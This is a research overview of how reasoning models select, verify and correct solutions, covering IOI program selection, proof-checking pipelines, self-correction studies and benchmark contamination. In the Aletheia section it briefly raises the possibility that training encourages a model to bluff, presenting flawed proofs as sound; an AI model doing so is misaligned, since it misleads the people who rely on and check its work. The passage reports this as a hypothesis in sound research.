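OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi chose which programs to submit. Each IOI problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote generators of random test inputs and validators to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The system ran every program on 256 of these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters, a way of voting on programs that look different but behave alike. It then ranked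 the clusters by a learned score, with penalties for programs that failed the generated tests or the sample tests published with the problem, and submitted the best candidates for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (estimated average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Clustering, tests and learned score | 213 |
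| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation used, out of 1,024 | 396 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points, so it was already writing good enough programs and the difficulty was identifying them. Compared with choosing submissions at random, careful selection added 57 points, while allowing 10,000 submissions added 206.

A simple test can provide much of the benefit of selection. On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807 without selection. Rejecting any program that failed the published sample tests raised the rating to 2,092, and using the full selection strategy raised it to 2,214. However, a program can pass the few sample tests and still fail on an unusual input or run too slowly on a large one.

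OpenAI later evaluated o3 on the same olympiad problems without the clustering, the learned score or the division into subtasks. o3 scored 396 points by sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. An early version of o3 also reached a rating of 2,724 on Codeforces. OpenAI concluded that o3 no longer needed the hand-built strategy. That is a fair conclusion about reaching gold, but o3 had also received much more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not test whether the old strategy would have raised o3's score further.

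Hand-built selection remains useful for other models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used clustering, ranking and submission in turn to reach gold at the 2025 olympiad with the open model gpt-oss-120b (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also combines trained models with a loop that generates and refines programs.

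### Why o3's own tests are stronger than rereading

o3 carried out part of the old strategy within its chain of thought. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. In OpenAI's example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on them and found no mismatch. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning, but doesn't report how often o3 checked its solutions this way or how many errors the checks caught.

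Making 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, using as few coins as possible, shows why this works. A fast program that always takes the largest coin that fits chooses 4, 1 and 1. A brute-force program tries every combination and finds 3 and 3. Rereading the fast program may not reveal the mistake, because every line does what it was meant to do. The mistake is assuming that taking the largest coin first is best, and a model that assumed this while writing may well assume it again while rereading. The brute-force program doesn't depend on that assumption. A computer also compares the two answers, so the result of the comparison doesn't rest on the model's judgement, and a mismatch identifies a specific input to debug.

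The check can fail if the model misreads the problem, because both programs will probably solve the same wrong one. Brute force is also practical only for small inputs, so the check can miss errors that appear only in large ones. And the task must have a slow but obviously correct method, which rules out most proofs.

### Criticism and revision: the Huang and Yang pipeline

For proofs in ordinary language, the usual substitute for a test is another run of the model as a critic. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a system entirely from prompts, with no extra training, web search or code. The same model plays every part:

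1. It writes a solution, under instructions to put rigour first and to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step, so this step also gives it room to continue.
3. Under a separate prompt, it checks the proof line by line and writes a report, without trying to fix anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification.
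4. It may review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof in response to the report and returns to the third step.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

Requiring a proof to pass all five checks makes sense if errors are easy to miss. If a single check has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, a majority vote of five independent checks would reject the proof only 16% of the time, while rejecting it after any objection would catch the flaw 83% of the time. The stricter rule also rejects more sound proofs. If each check wrongly objects to 5% of them, at least one of the five will object to 23%. Repeating the check also doesn't help with flaws the model never notices.

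Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested both rules on olympiad proofs that people had graded. Voting among checks made almost no difference, while rejecting a proof if any check found fault gave better results as they added checks. Rejecting on any complaint requires a capable critic. They examined 10 proofs that the graders had rated sound but Gemini 3 Pro had rejected, and found a critical error in 8. Of 20 such objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense.

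Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, all but Problem 6, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The models had scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively when MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, had each one choose the best of its own 32 solutions.

Huang and Yang ran the pipeline on each problem as often as they needed and did not report how many runs failed, so the figure of five out of six is not a success rate for a single run. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints on two problems, suggesting induction for one and coordinates for the other. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

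MathArena's test of the pipeline is stronger evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which was held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

Huang, Tang and colleagues found a smaller gain when they used a similar loop with Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 IMO. The model scored 13 points out of 42 on a direct attempt and 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof. It scored 22 when the checks began with the whole proof and then examined smaller and smaller parts. The first version of the loop used about ten times as many tokens as the direct attempt, and the second about eight times as many. Both lowered the score on Problem 5 from 6 points to 4, and on another set of problems,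 revisions turned some correct solutions into wrong ones. Such losses don't show in a total score, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a study of replacing the majority answer, counts corrected and spoiled answers separately.

### Aletheia: from contests to research

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system in which Google DeepMind applied the same idea to research mathematics. Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier judges it. If the solution has minor faults, it goes to a reviser; if it is critically flawed, the generator starts again (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*). If no solution passes before a preset limit, Aletheia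 can report that it found none.

The verifier works separately from the generator's chain of thought. Feng and colleagues found that the model then identified flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that a long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion look well supported, or that training may encourage the model to bluff, but they did not test either explanation.

Aletheia scored 93% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, and 95% with a newer base model. It answered fewer than 60% of the exercises in an internal doctoral-level set, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Declining to answer is useful here because an expert may need hours to find the flaw in a wrong proof.

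Open research problems were much harder. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 questions that a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed as open. It returned 212 solutions that its verifier considered potentially correct, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them:

| Grade | Solutions | Share of those graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
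| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier narrowed the search considerably, but it still passed more than two flawed solutions for every correct one. Many of the 50 unintended readings made the question trivial.

The 13 successes also show how hard it is to distinguish a new derivation from recall. In five of them, Aletheia found answers already in the literature. As many as nine once seemed new, but that number had dropped to five by the time of Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), and to four in a later count. One problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. The researchers searched Aletheia's reasoning and found no direct copying, but acknowledged that the model could have learned the solution in pre-training.

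Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had withheld their solutions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran it with two base models. Both versions offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. By the majority view of the experts consulted, one version got four right and the other five. When people chose the better solution to each problem, the total was six out of ten, although two of seven experts rejected the proof for Problem 8.

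### How much comes from the model

The most direct comparison is between Aletheia and Deep Think alone, with the same base model. Deep Think used about twice the computation and solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved. This suggests that Aletheia's procedure helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because the researchers chose the problems from its successes and did not look for problems that only Deep Think could solve. On the doctoral-level exercises, which were not selected this way, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think at most about 38%.

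Improvements to the model can matter more. The January 2026 version of Deep Think matched the July 2025 version's scores on olympiad proofs with about a hundredth of the computation. It also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO with simple prompting and a very large amount of computation. Huang and Yang's pipeline had failed on that problem with all three of its models. The problem had been public for six months by the time Deep Think solved it, so Feng and colleagues do not claim that the model had never seen it.

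## Testing whether a model's checks change its answers

Aletheia and similar systems check a finished solution in a separate run, so researchers can count how many solutions the checks reject or repair. Reasoning models also check their work within a single chain of thought, where they write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", but these phrases alone don't show whether the checking improves the answer.

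### How the tests work

The usual procedure starts by marking every line of the chain of thought that gives an answer to the problem. Suppose a model is asked how many different people someone played a game with. It writes that 9 groups of 4 make 36 people, then notes that it has counted three of them twice and writes 33. It repeats the subtraction and gets 33 again. If 33 is correct, the first of these three candidate answers is wrong, the change from 36 to 33 is a correction, and the second 33 is a confirmation. A check can also confirm a wrong answer, replace one wrong answer with another, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

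Counting these cases shows how often answers change, but not what would have happened without the checks. To find that out, researchers can stop the reasoning at the first candidate answer and measure how much accuracy falls. They can also change a correct step to a wrong one and let the model continue, to see whether it recovers. Both methods need the raw chain of thought, so most of these tests use models that anyone can download.

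### Checks after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics sets. A language model identified the candidate answers in each solution, and a program compared them with the answer key. People reviewed 426 of the identified answers and accepted 94%.

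More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (about 15% to 41% according to the token counts in the paper's appendix) and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The table shows the accuracy of the first answer and then the final answer for four of the models.

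| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.8% → 35.4% | 85.2% → 90.8% | 61.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% → 70.8% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 81.2% → 84.7% |
| Magistral Small | 70.4% → 72.9% | 94.0% → 97.0% | 82.0% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 85.8% → 86.2% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 89.1% → 90.6% |

Corrections are rare partly because first answers are usually right. Checking still removed many of R1's mistakes on easy problems, but very few on hard ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the share of R1's answers that were wrong fell from 4.8% to 1.6%, a reduction of two-thirds. On the much harder AIME problems, it fell only from 14.2% to 13.8%.

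Some of the apparent gain may come from errors in marking the answers. If the language model mistook an unfinished result for an answer, the rest of the calculation would look like a correction. About 6% of the marked answers were faulty, which is more than the gain the study was trying to measure.

R1 also checked more on easier problems, where it had less need to. It gave an answer about six times per solution on MATH-500 and about three times on AIME 2025, which is harder. Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

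Kang and colleagues tested what happens without the later checks by training a small model to detect candidate answers and using it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5-point gain they had found by counting, so the two results support each other. They then added a second small model to predict which problems would benefit from more checking, and let Qwen3-8B continue to a third answer on those. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

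### What models learn from examples of checking

If checks rarely change answers, it is unclear why training on solutions full of checks improves models. To find out, Kang and colleagues selected correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of the training data, cutting each solution off after its first answer in the first version, after its second in the second, and so on. They then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest solutions covered about twice as many problems as the one with the longest.

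Even so, training on the longest solutions instead of the shortest raised accuracy, mostly by improving the models' first answers. When Qwen3-8B had written the solutions, the average gain was 4.05 points, with 3.75 from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. When R1 had written them, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections supplied 1.15. The researchers suggest that repeated checking shows a model several ways to solve the same problem, but they did not test this explanation.

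To test whether examples of successful corrections teach a model to correct itself, the researchers trained models on five further sets, in which the share of solutions containing a correction ranged from none to all. The share made no consistent difference. Models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time, whichever set they had trained on.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In MiroMind-M1, a 7-billion-parameter model, it added 7.7 points through better first answers and 0.1 through reflections. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it added 4.6 and 0.3. Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe to avoid this pattern. When a model writes "wait" more often as its scores rise, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, most of the improvement may therefore come from getting more problems right the first time.

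### Checks on the way to an answer

Kang and colleagues do not count corrections that a model makes before its first answer. If a model makes a mistake in its third step, fixes it in the fifth and reaches the right answer in the tenth, they would record a correct first answer and no correction.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these earlier checks in four reasoning models. They used GPT-5 to label each step and distinguished rethinking, where the model changes its strategy, from rechecking, where it verifies a result it already has. Together, these reflective steps often made up a third or more of the chain of thought. In Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and 85–95% of those only confirmed the earlier result.

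So at most 5–15% of rechecks fixed something, but those could still matter a great deal. If a solution contains 20 rechecks and one in ten fixes an error, the model has corrected two mistakes, either of which might have made the final answer wrong. These figures leave out rethinking, which can also rescue a solution.

Long and colleagues then built a system to skip unnecessary rechecks. When the model begins a recheck, the system looks up similar ones from earlier solutions. If those rarely found an error, it inserts a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with little change in accuracy. The result shows that many rechecks are redundant, but it doesn't show that a model could do without them altogether, because the system was designed to keep the ones most likely to help.

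The kind of reflection may matter more than the amount. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 categories and found that checks after an answer were mostly shallow. The models reviewed what they had written but rarely looked for the cause of an error or changed their strategy. The researchers then prompted the models to reflect more fully in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, and the models answered 43 correctly. Any second attempt would probably have fixed some of these, and changing an answer that is already wrong can't make it worse, so the benefit would be smaller on ordinary problems, where some first answers are right.

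### Changes of approach in small models

DeepSeek's "aha moment" was a change of approach in the middle of a solution. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes in more than a million chains of thought. Most of these chains came from three models they trained with GRPO: Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,000 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B for 500. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. They counted a change of approach only if the text contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the plan had changed.

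About 6% of the chains of thought contained such a change, and those chains usually ended in wrong answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.6% of attempts with a change were right, compared with 16.4% of those without. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because about five-sixths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, where the model almost never solved a puzzle anyway. On MATH-500 alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Adjusting for which problem the model was solving reduced that gap from 18 points to about 8. On the crosswords, attempts with a change were right more often, but the difference was not statistically reliable after the same adjustment.

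A model is more likely to change approach when its solution is already going badly, so the remaining gap on MATH-500 doesn't show that changing approach did any harm. The study does show that these changes were too rare to explain much of the models' success.

It is weaker evidence about models such as o1, because training raised the smallest model's score on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%, so that model never became a strong reasoner. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and again found that attempts in which it changed approach did worse. However, R1 scored only about 54% on MATH-500 in their tests, while the later version that Kang and colleagues tested scored 98.4%. Such a large difference suggests that something in the set-up prevented R1 from working normally.

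### Prompting a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested reconsideration directly. After each attempt, they queried the model again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and told it to work step by step. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The paper's introduction links this figure to cases in which the model was uncertain, but it covers all 320,000 pairs of attempts.

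The second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Two random attempts would have produced roughly equal numbers of each, so the added instruction had an effect. It is less clear which part of the instruction helped, since asking a small model to work step by step might have been enough.

The researchers measured uncertainty using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a larger set of 464,000 pairs, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth of attempts and by 5.8 points for the rest. Uncertain attempts were wrong more often, so there were more mistakes to fix on the second attempt. After the researchers adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second attempt. In a smaller experiment with three wordings of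 the instruction, there was still a clear relationship after similar adjustments, so it is unclear whether developers should have models reconsider only the answers they are uncertain about.

The effect varied by model and task. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2. The chat models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 also became less accurate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained less than half a point on the crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

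### Recovering from planted errors

A planted error gives even models that seldom make mistakes something to correct. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced a mistake, such as moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

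In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and changed the rate to $12.

The table shows accuracy with no planted error, with an error planted in the model's own opening, and with an error planted in an opening written by another model.

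| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, own opening | GSM8K, other opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% |

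R1 and QwQ are the only reasoning models here. R1 is also much larger than the others, but QwQ, with only 32 billion parameters, recovered more often than the two chat models with over 70 billion, which suggests that reasoning training helps. QwQ did much worse when another model had written the opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-checking. The chat models recovered often enough for Silver and colleagues to conclude that reasoning training strengthens an ability models already have.

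In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran a similar test on 13 newer models. They gave each model a GSM8K problem and the beginning of the data set's solution, with one sum changed to a wrong result. Average accuracy fell by 18 points. Ministral 3B dropped from 80% to 22% and GPT-4o mini from 98% to 73%, while GPT-5.2 dropped only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% without the error and 99% with it. Each score comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

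Their examples show three ways models responded to an arithmetic error in a solution. When the solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. When another solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large reworked that same problem correctly without identifying the error.

Recovery depends heavily on the type of error. Llama 3.1 8B kept 61% accuracy after an arithmetic error, far more than the much larger Gemma 2 27B did in the earlier test. This is probably because an error like 40 − 7 = 89 is visibly false, whereas an overtime rate of 1.5 looks reasonable until the model compares it with the question. A single recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of error.

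The largest of these studies is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers altered the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through, then sampled eight continuations from each. They used only problems that all nine models had already solved. When they inserted a plausible wrong step 30% of the way into a logic problem, eight of the nine models still reached the right answer at least 94% of the time. After five wrong steps with some reasoning in between, those eight succeeded at least 84% of the time. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, succeeded 63% of the time after one wrong step and 46% after five.

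The models also wrote more when they recovered. A wrong step made the chain of thought 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error was not the cause. Replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chain of thought by 53% to 665%.

Von Recum and colleagues tested what recovery depends on by having one model continue from another's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B reached the right answer 97% of the time when it continued from the smallest model's reasoning, but the smallest model did so 67% of the time when it continued from QwQ-32B's. Recovery seems to depend much more on the model that continues than on the quality of the earlier reasoning.

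### Whether expressions of doubt help

In ordinary chains of thought, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about earlier reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues found that doubt rose sharply after text was inserted into the chain and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in solutions that ended correctly.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sometimes expressed doubt even when it had found no error. After a correct step from another model, it wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Unfamiliar wording alone may trigger a check.

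Rewriting the earlier reasoning in different words had the opposite effect. The new version contained about half as much doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, usually writing much less. Accuracy fell more consistently than after planted errors, even though the rewriting was meant to preserve the content. This suggests that doubt is useful, but the rewriting also changed other features of the text, and GPT-5.1 judged that 2% to 8% of the rewritten versions no longer had equivalent reasoning.

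Adding the word "Wait" after each alteration tests doubt more directly. After a wrong step or an invented fact, it raised success on the logic problems by about one point or less, because most models already recovered nearly every time. When the inserted text had started on an unrelated topic, it raised success by up to 20.5 points. Prompting for doubt is evidently most useful when a model's reasoning has moved away from the question.

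### Signals inside the model

A model could contain information about whether its answer is right without expressing any doubt in the text. Researchers can look for this information in the activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute for each token. They record activations from many right and wrong solutions, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones. The probe has to work on new problems, because otherwise it might only have learned to recognise particular questions.

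von Recum and colleagues trained probes, but to distinguish altered chains of thought from unaltered ones. In the later layers, their probes recognised rewritten reasoning with up to 99.6% accuracy. This shows that the models process another writer's style differently from their own. It doesn't show that they can tell right reasoning from wrong, because the rewritten text was meant to keep the same mathematics.

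The entropy measurements are weak evidence that the model has a signal of whether its answer is correct. In the tests by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, the smallest model got 19.7% of its most uncertain MATH-500 attempts right and 35.9% of the others. On the crosswords, the difference was only about one percentage point. Even on mathematics, the model didn't seem to use the signal, since it changed its approach less often when it was uncertain. Entropy also reflects a problem's difficulty, so it can help predict wrong answers without showing which step is wrong.

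### Why models fix planted errors more often than their own

Some of the same models appear in both kinds of study. In the logic test, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94% of the time after a planted wrong step. On AIME 2025, its first answer was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and its later checks together raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Similarly, R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered 95% of the time in the logic test but gained only 1.2 points on AIME 2025.

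The choice of problems explains much of this. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that the models had already solved, whereas a model that gets an AIME problem wrong may not know any method that works, and rereading its solution won't supply one. This also fits the finding that checks removed most mistakes on MATH-500 but few on the AIME, because mistakes on easier problems are more likely to be slips.

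Whether an error was planted or made by the model probably matters too. A planted step is often one the model would not have written, so it conflicts with what the model would calculate next, whereas a model checking its own mistake may simply repeat it. Silver and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their planted errors may have been easier to spot than natural ones. SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2 showed that training can improve a model's ability to judge its own work, but a high recovery rate after planted errors is not enough to show that a model has improved in this way.

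A model could also recover from a planted error by remembering the solution, since GSM8K and many contest problems have been public for years. Silver and colleagues also tested problems with the same structure as some from GSM8K but different names and numbers. After an error in its own opening, R1's score fell from 95% to 90% on the original problems and from 98% to 80% on the new versions. We would expect the larger drop on the new versions if R1 had partly relied on memory, but it is only a hint, because the other models showed no such clear pattern and some of R1's responses were missing.

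A better test would plant errors the model is likely to make. Silver and colleagues suggest choosing wrong continuations that the model gives a high probability. This requires access to its token probabilities. Using problems written after the model was trained would also prevent it from correcting the error by recalling a published solution.

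## Looking for test questions in the training data

A model can repeat a published solution only if its training data contained that solution. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Most developers keep this data private, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in what the model writes.

### How contamination happens

Much of this contamination is probably accidental. Some of the web text used in pre-training comes from public code repositories that store benchmark questions next to their official solutions. A developer who filters out those files may still pick up the same questions from contest archives, forums or textbooks. Fine-tuning can add more, for example when the worked solutions cover questions from a test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning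 Models* that some developers may also include test questions on purpose to rise on leaderboards.

Benchmark creators can password-protect their files. They can also add a canary string, a unique line of text that lets developers find and discard any document containing it. Developers can't use the canary to find copies of the questions that leave it out.

### Searching the data and testing the model

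A researcher with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from each test question. This is possible for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. But the search misses translations and rewordings. The results of Ruis and colleagues also suggest that a match doesn't show that the model drew on that document when it answered.

The training data for o1 and o3 is private, so researchers can only check it for test questions indirectly. Some methods compare the probability a model gives to a test question with the probability it gives to similar new text. Others check whether the model can reproduce the question.

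Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Several methods worked reasonably well straight after fine-tuning, but further reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect, while the models kept much of the improvement that came from contamination. When the researchers contaminated a model that could already reason, as the last step of training, most methods did little better than guessing. One reason is that the contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen. A reasoning model that passes these tests may therefore still be contaminated.

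### Asking a model to finish the question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a question and had them continue it. One question in MATH-500 asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors. The opening words give no hint of 2²⁴, so the question was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

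The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than all three models, so they show how often a model can complete a question it hasn't seen. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions exactly and Llama completed three. AIME questions often end with a stock instruction, such as finding m + n, which a model can guess. Given only the first 60%, no model completed any question on the newer tests, so the 54.6% on MATH-500 is strong evidence of contamination.

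Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question, compared with 72.2% when given the whole question. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2% and 7%. A few of these answers may be lucky guesses, because they checked only the final answer.

A model can also memorise a question without being able to answer it. Given the first 80% of each of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording of 17 but answered only four correctly. It also got four right when given the full questions. So for most of these questions, having seen them in training did not give the model a solution. A correct answer is less trustworthy if the question was in the training data, but the model may still have worked it out.

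A failed completion is even harder to interpret. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer base model, completed 32.0% of the questions, while Qwen3-8B, the same model after further training, completed only 5.8%. The further training probably taught the model to respond to text instead of continuing it, and is unlikely to have erased the questions from its memory. OpenAI released o1 and o3 only after training of this kind, so a low completion rate would not show that their training data was free of test questions.

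### Training with meaningless rewards

Contamination may also explain a strange result from RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 points |
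| The original model's most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance (each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward) | +21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | +13.8 |

A spurious reward is one unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Random rewards gave Qwen nearly three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did, but spurious rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The effect on Qwen also depended on the test's date. Random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 AIME every reward except the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

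Part of the gain probably came from how the researchers presented the questions. A chat template is a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to use one. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to about 71%, so it may mostly have restored the accuracy lost by using the template. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, above the model's score without the template.

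### How a random reward can change a model

With random rewards, a good attempt is as likely to score below its group's average as above it, so GRPO's updates to any token's probability should cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the random updates don't quite cancel out because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clipping can therefore limit only decreases in this token's probability. Over many random updates, text the model was already likely to write becomes even more likely.

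When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain, although scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping explains the gains in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that its effect is too small to teach a model anything useful, and also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, a stronger model writes fewer wrong attempts that a random reward could reinforce, so this training harms it less.

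Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues proposed that this was writing code. Before training on random rewards, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 solutions contained Python, which the model could not run, so it made up the output. About 61% of these solutions were right, compared with roughly a third of those written only in words. The training raised the share with Python to over 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no further training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

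But code can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when the researchers rewarded the wrong answers only if the solution contained no Python. Code and memory are also compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues found Python in some of the solutions Qwen wrote to questions it was shown only in part, so the stored solutions may have contained code.

### A test on new arithmetic

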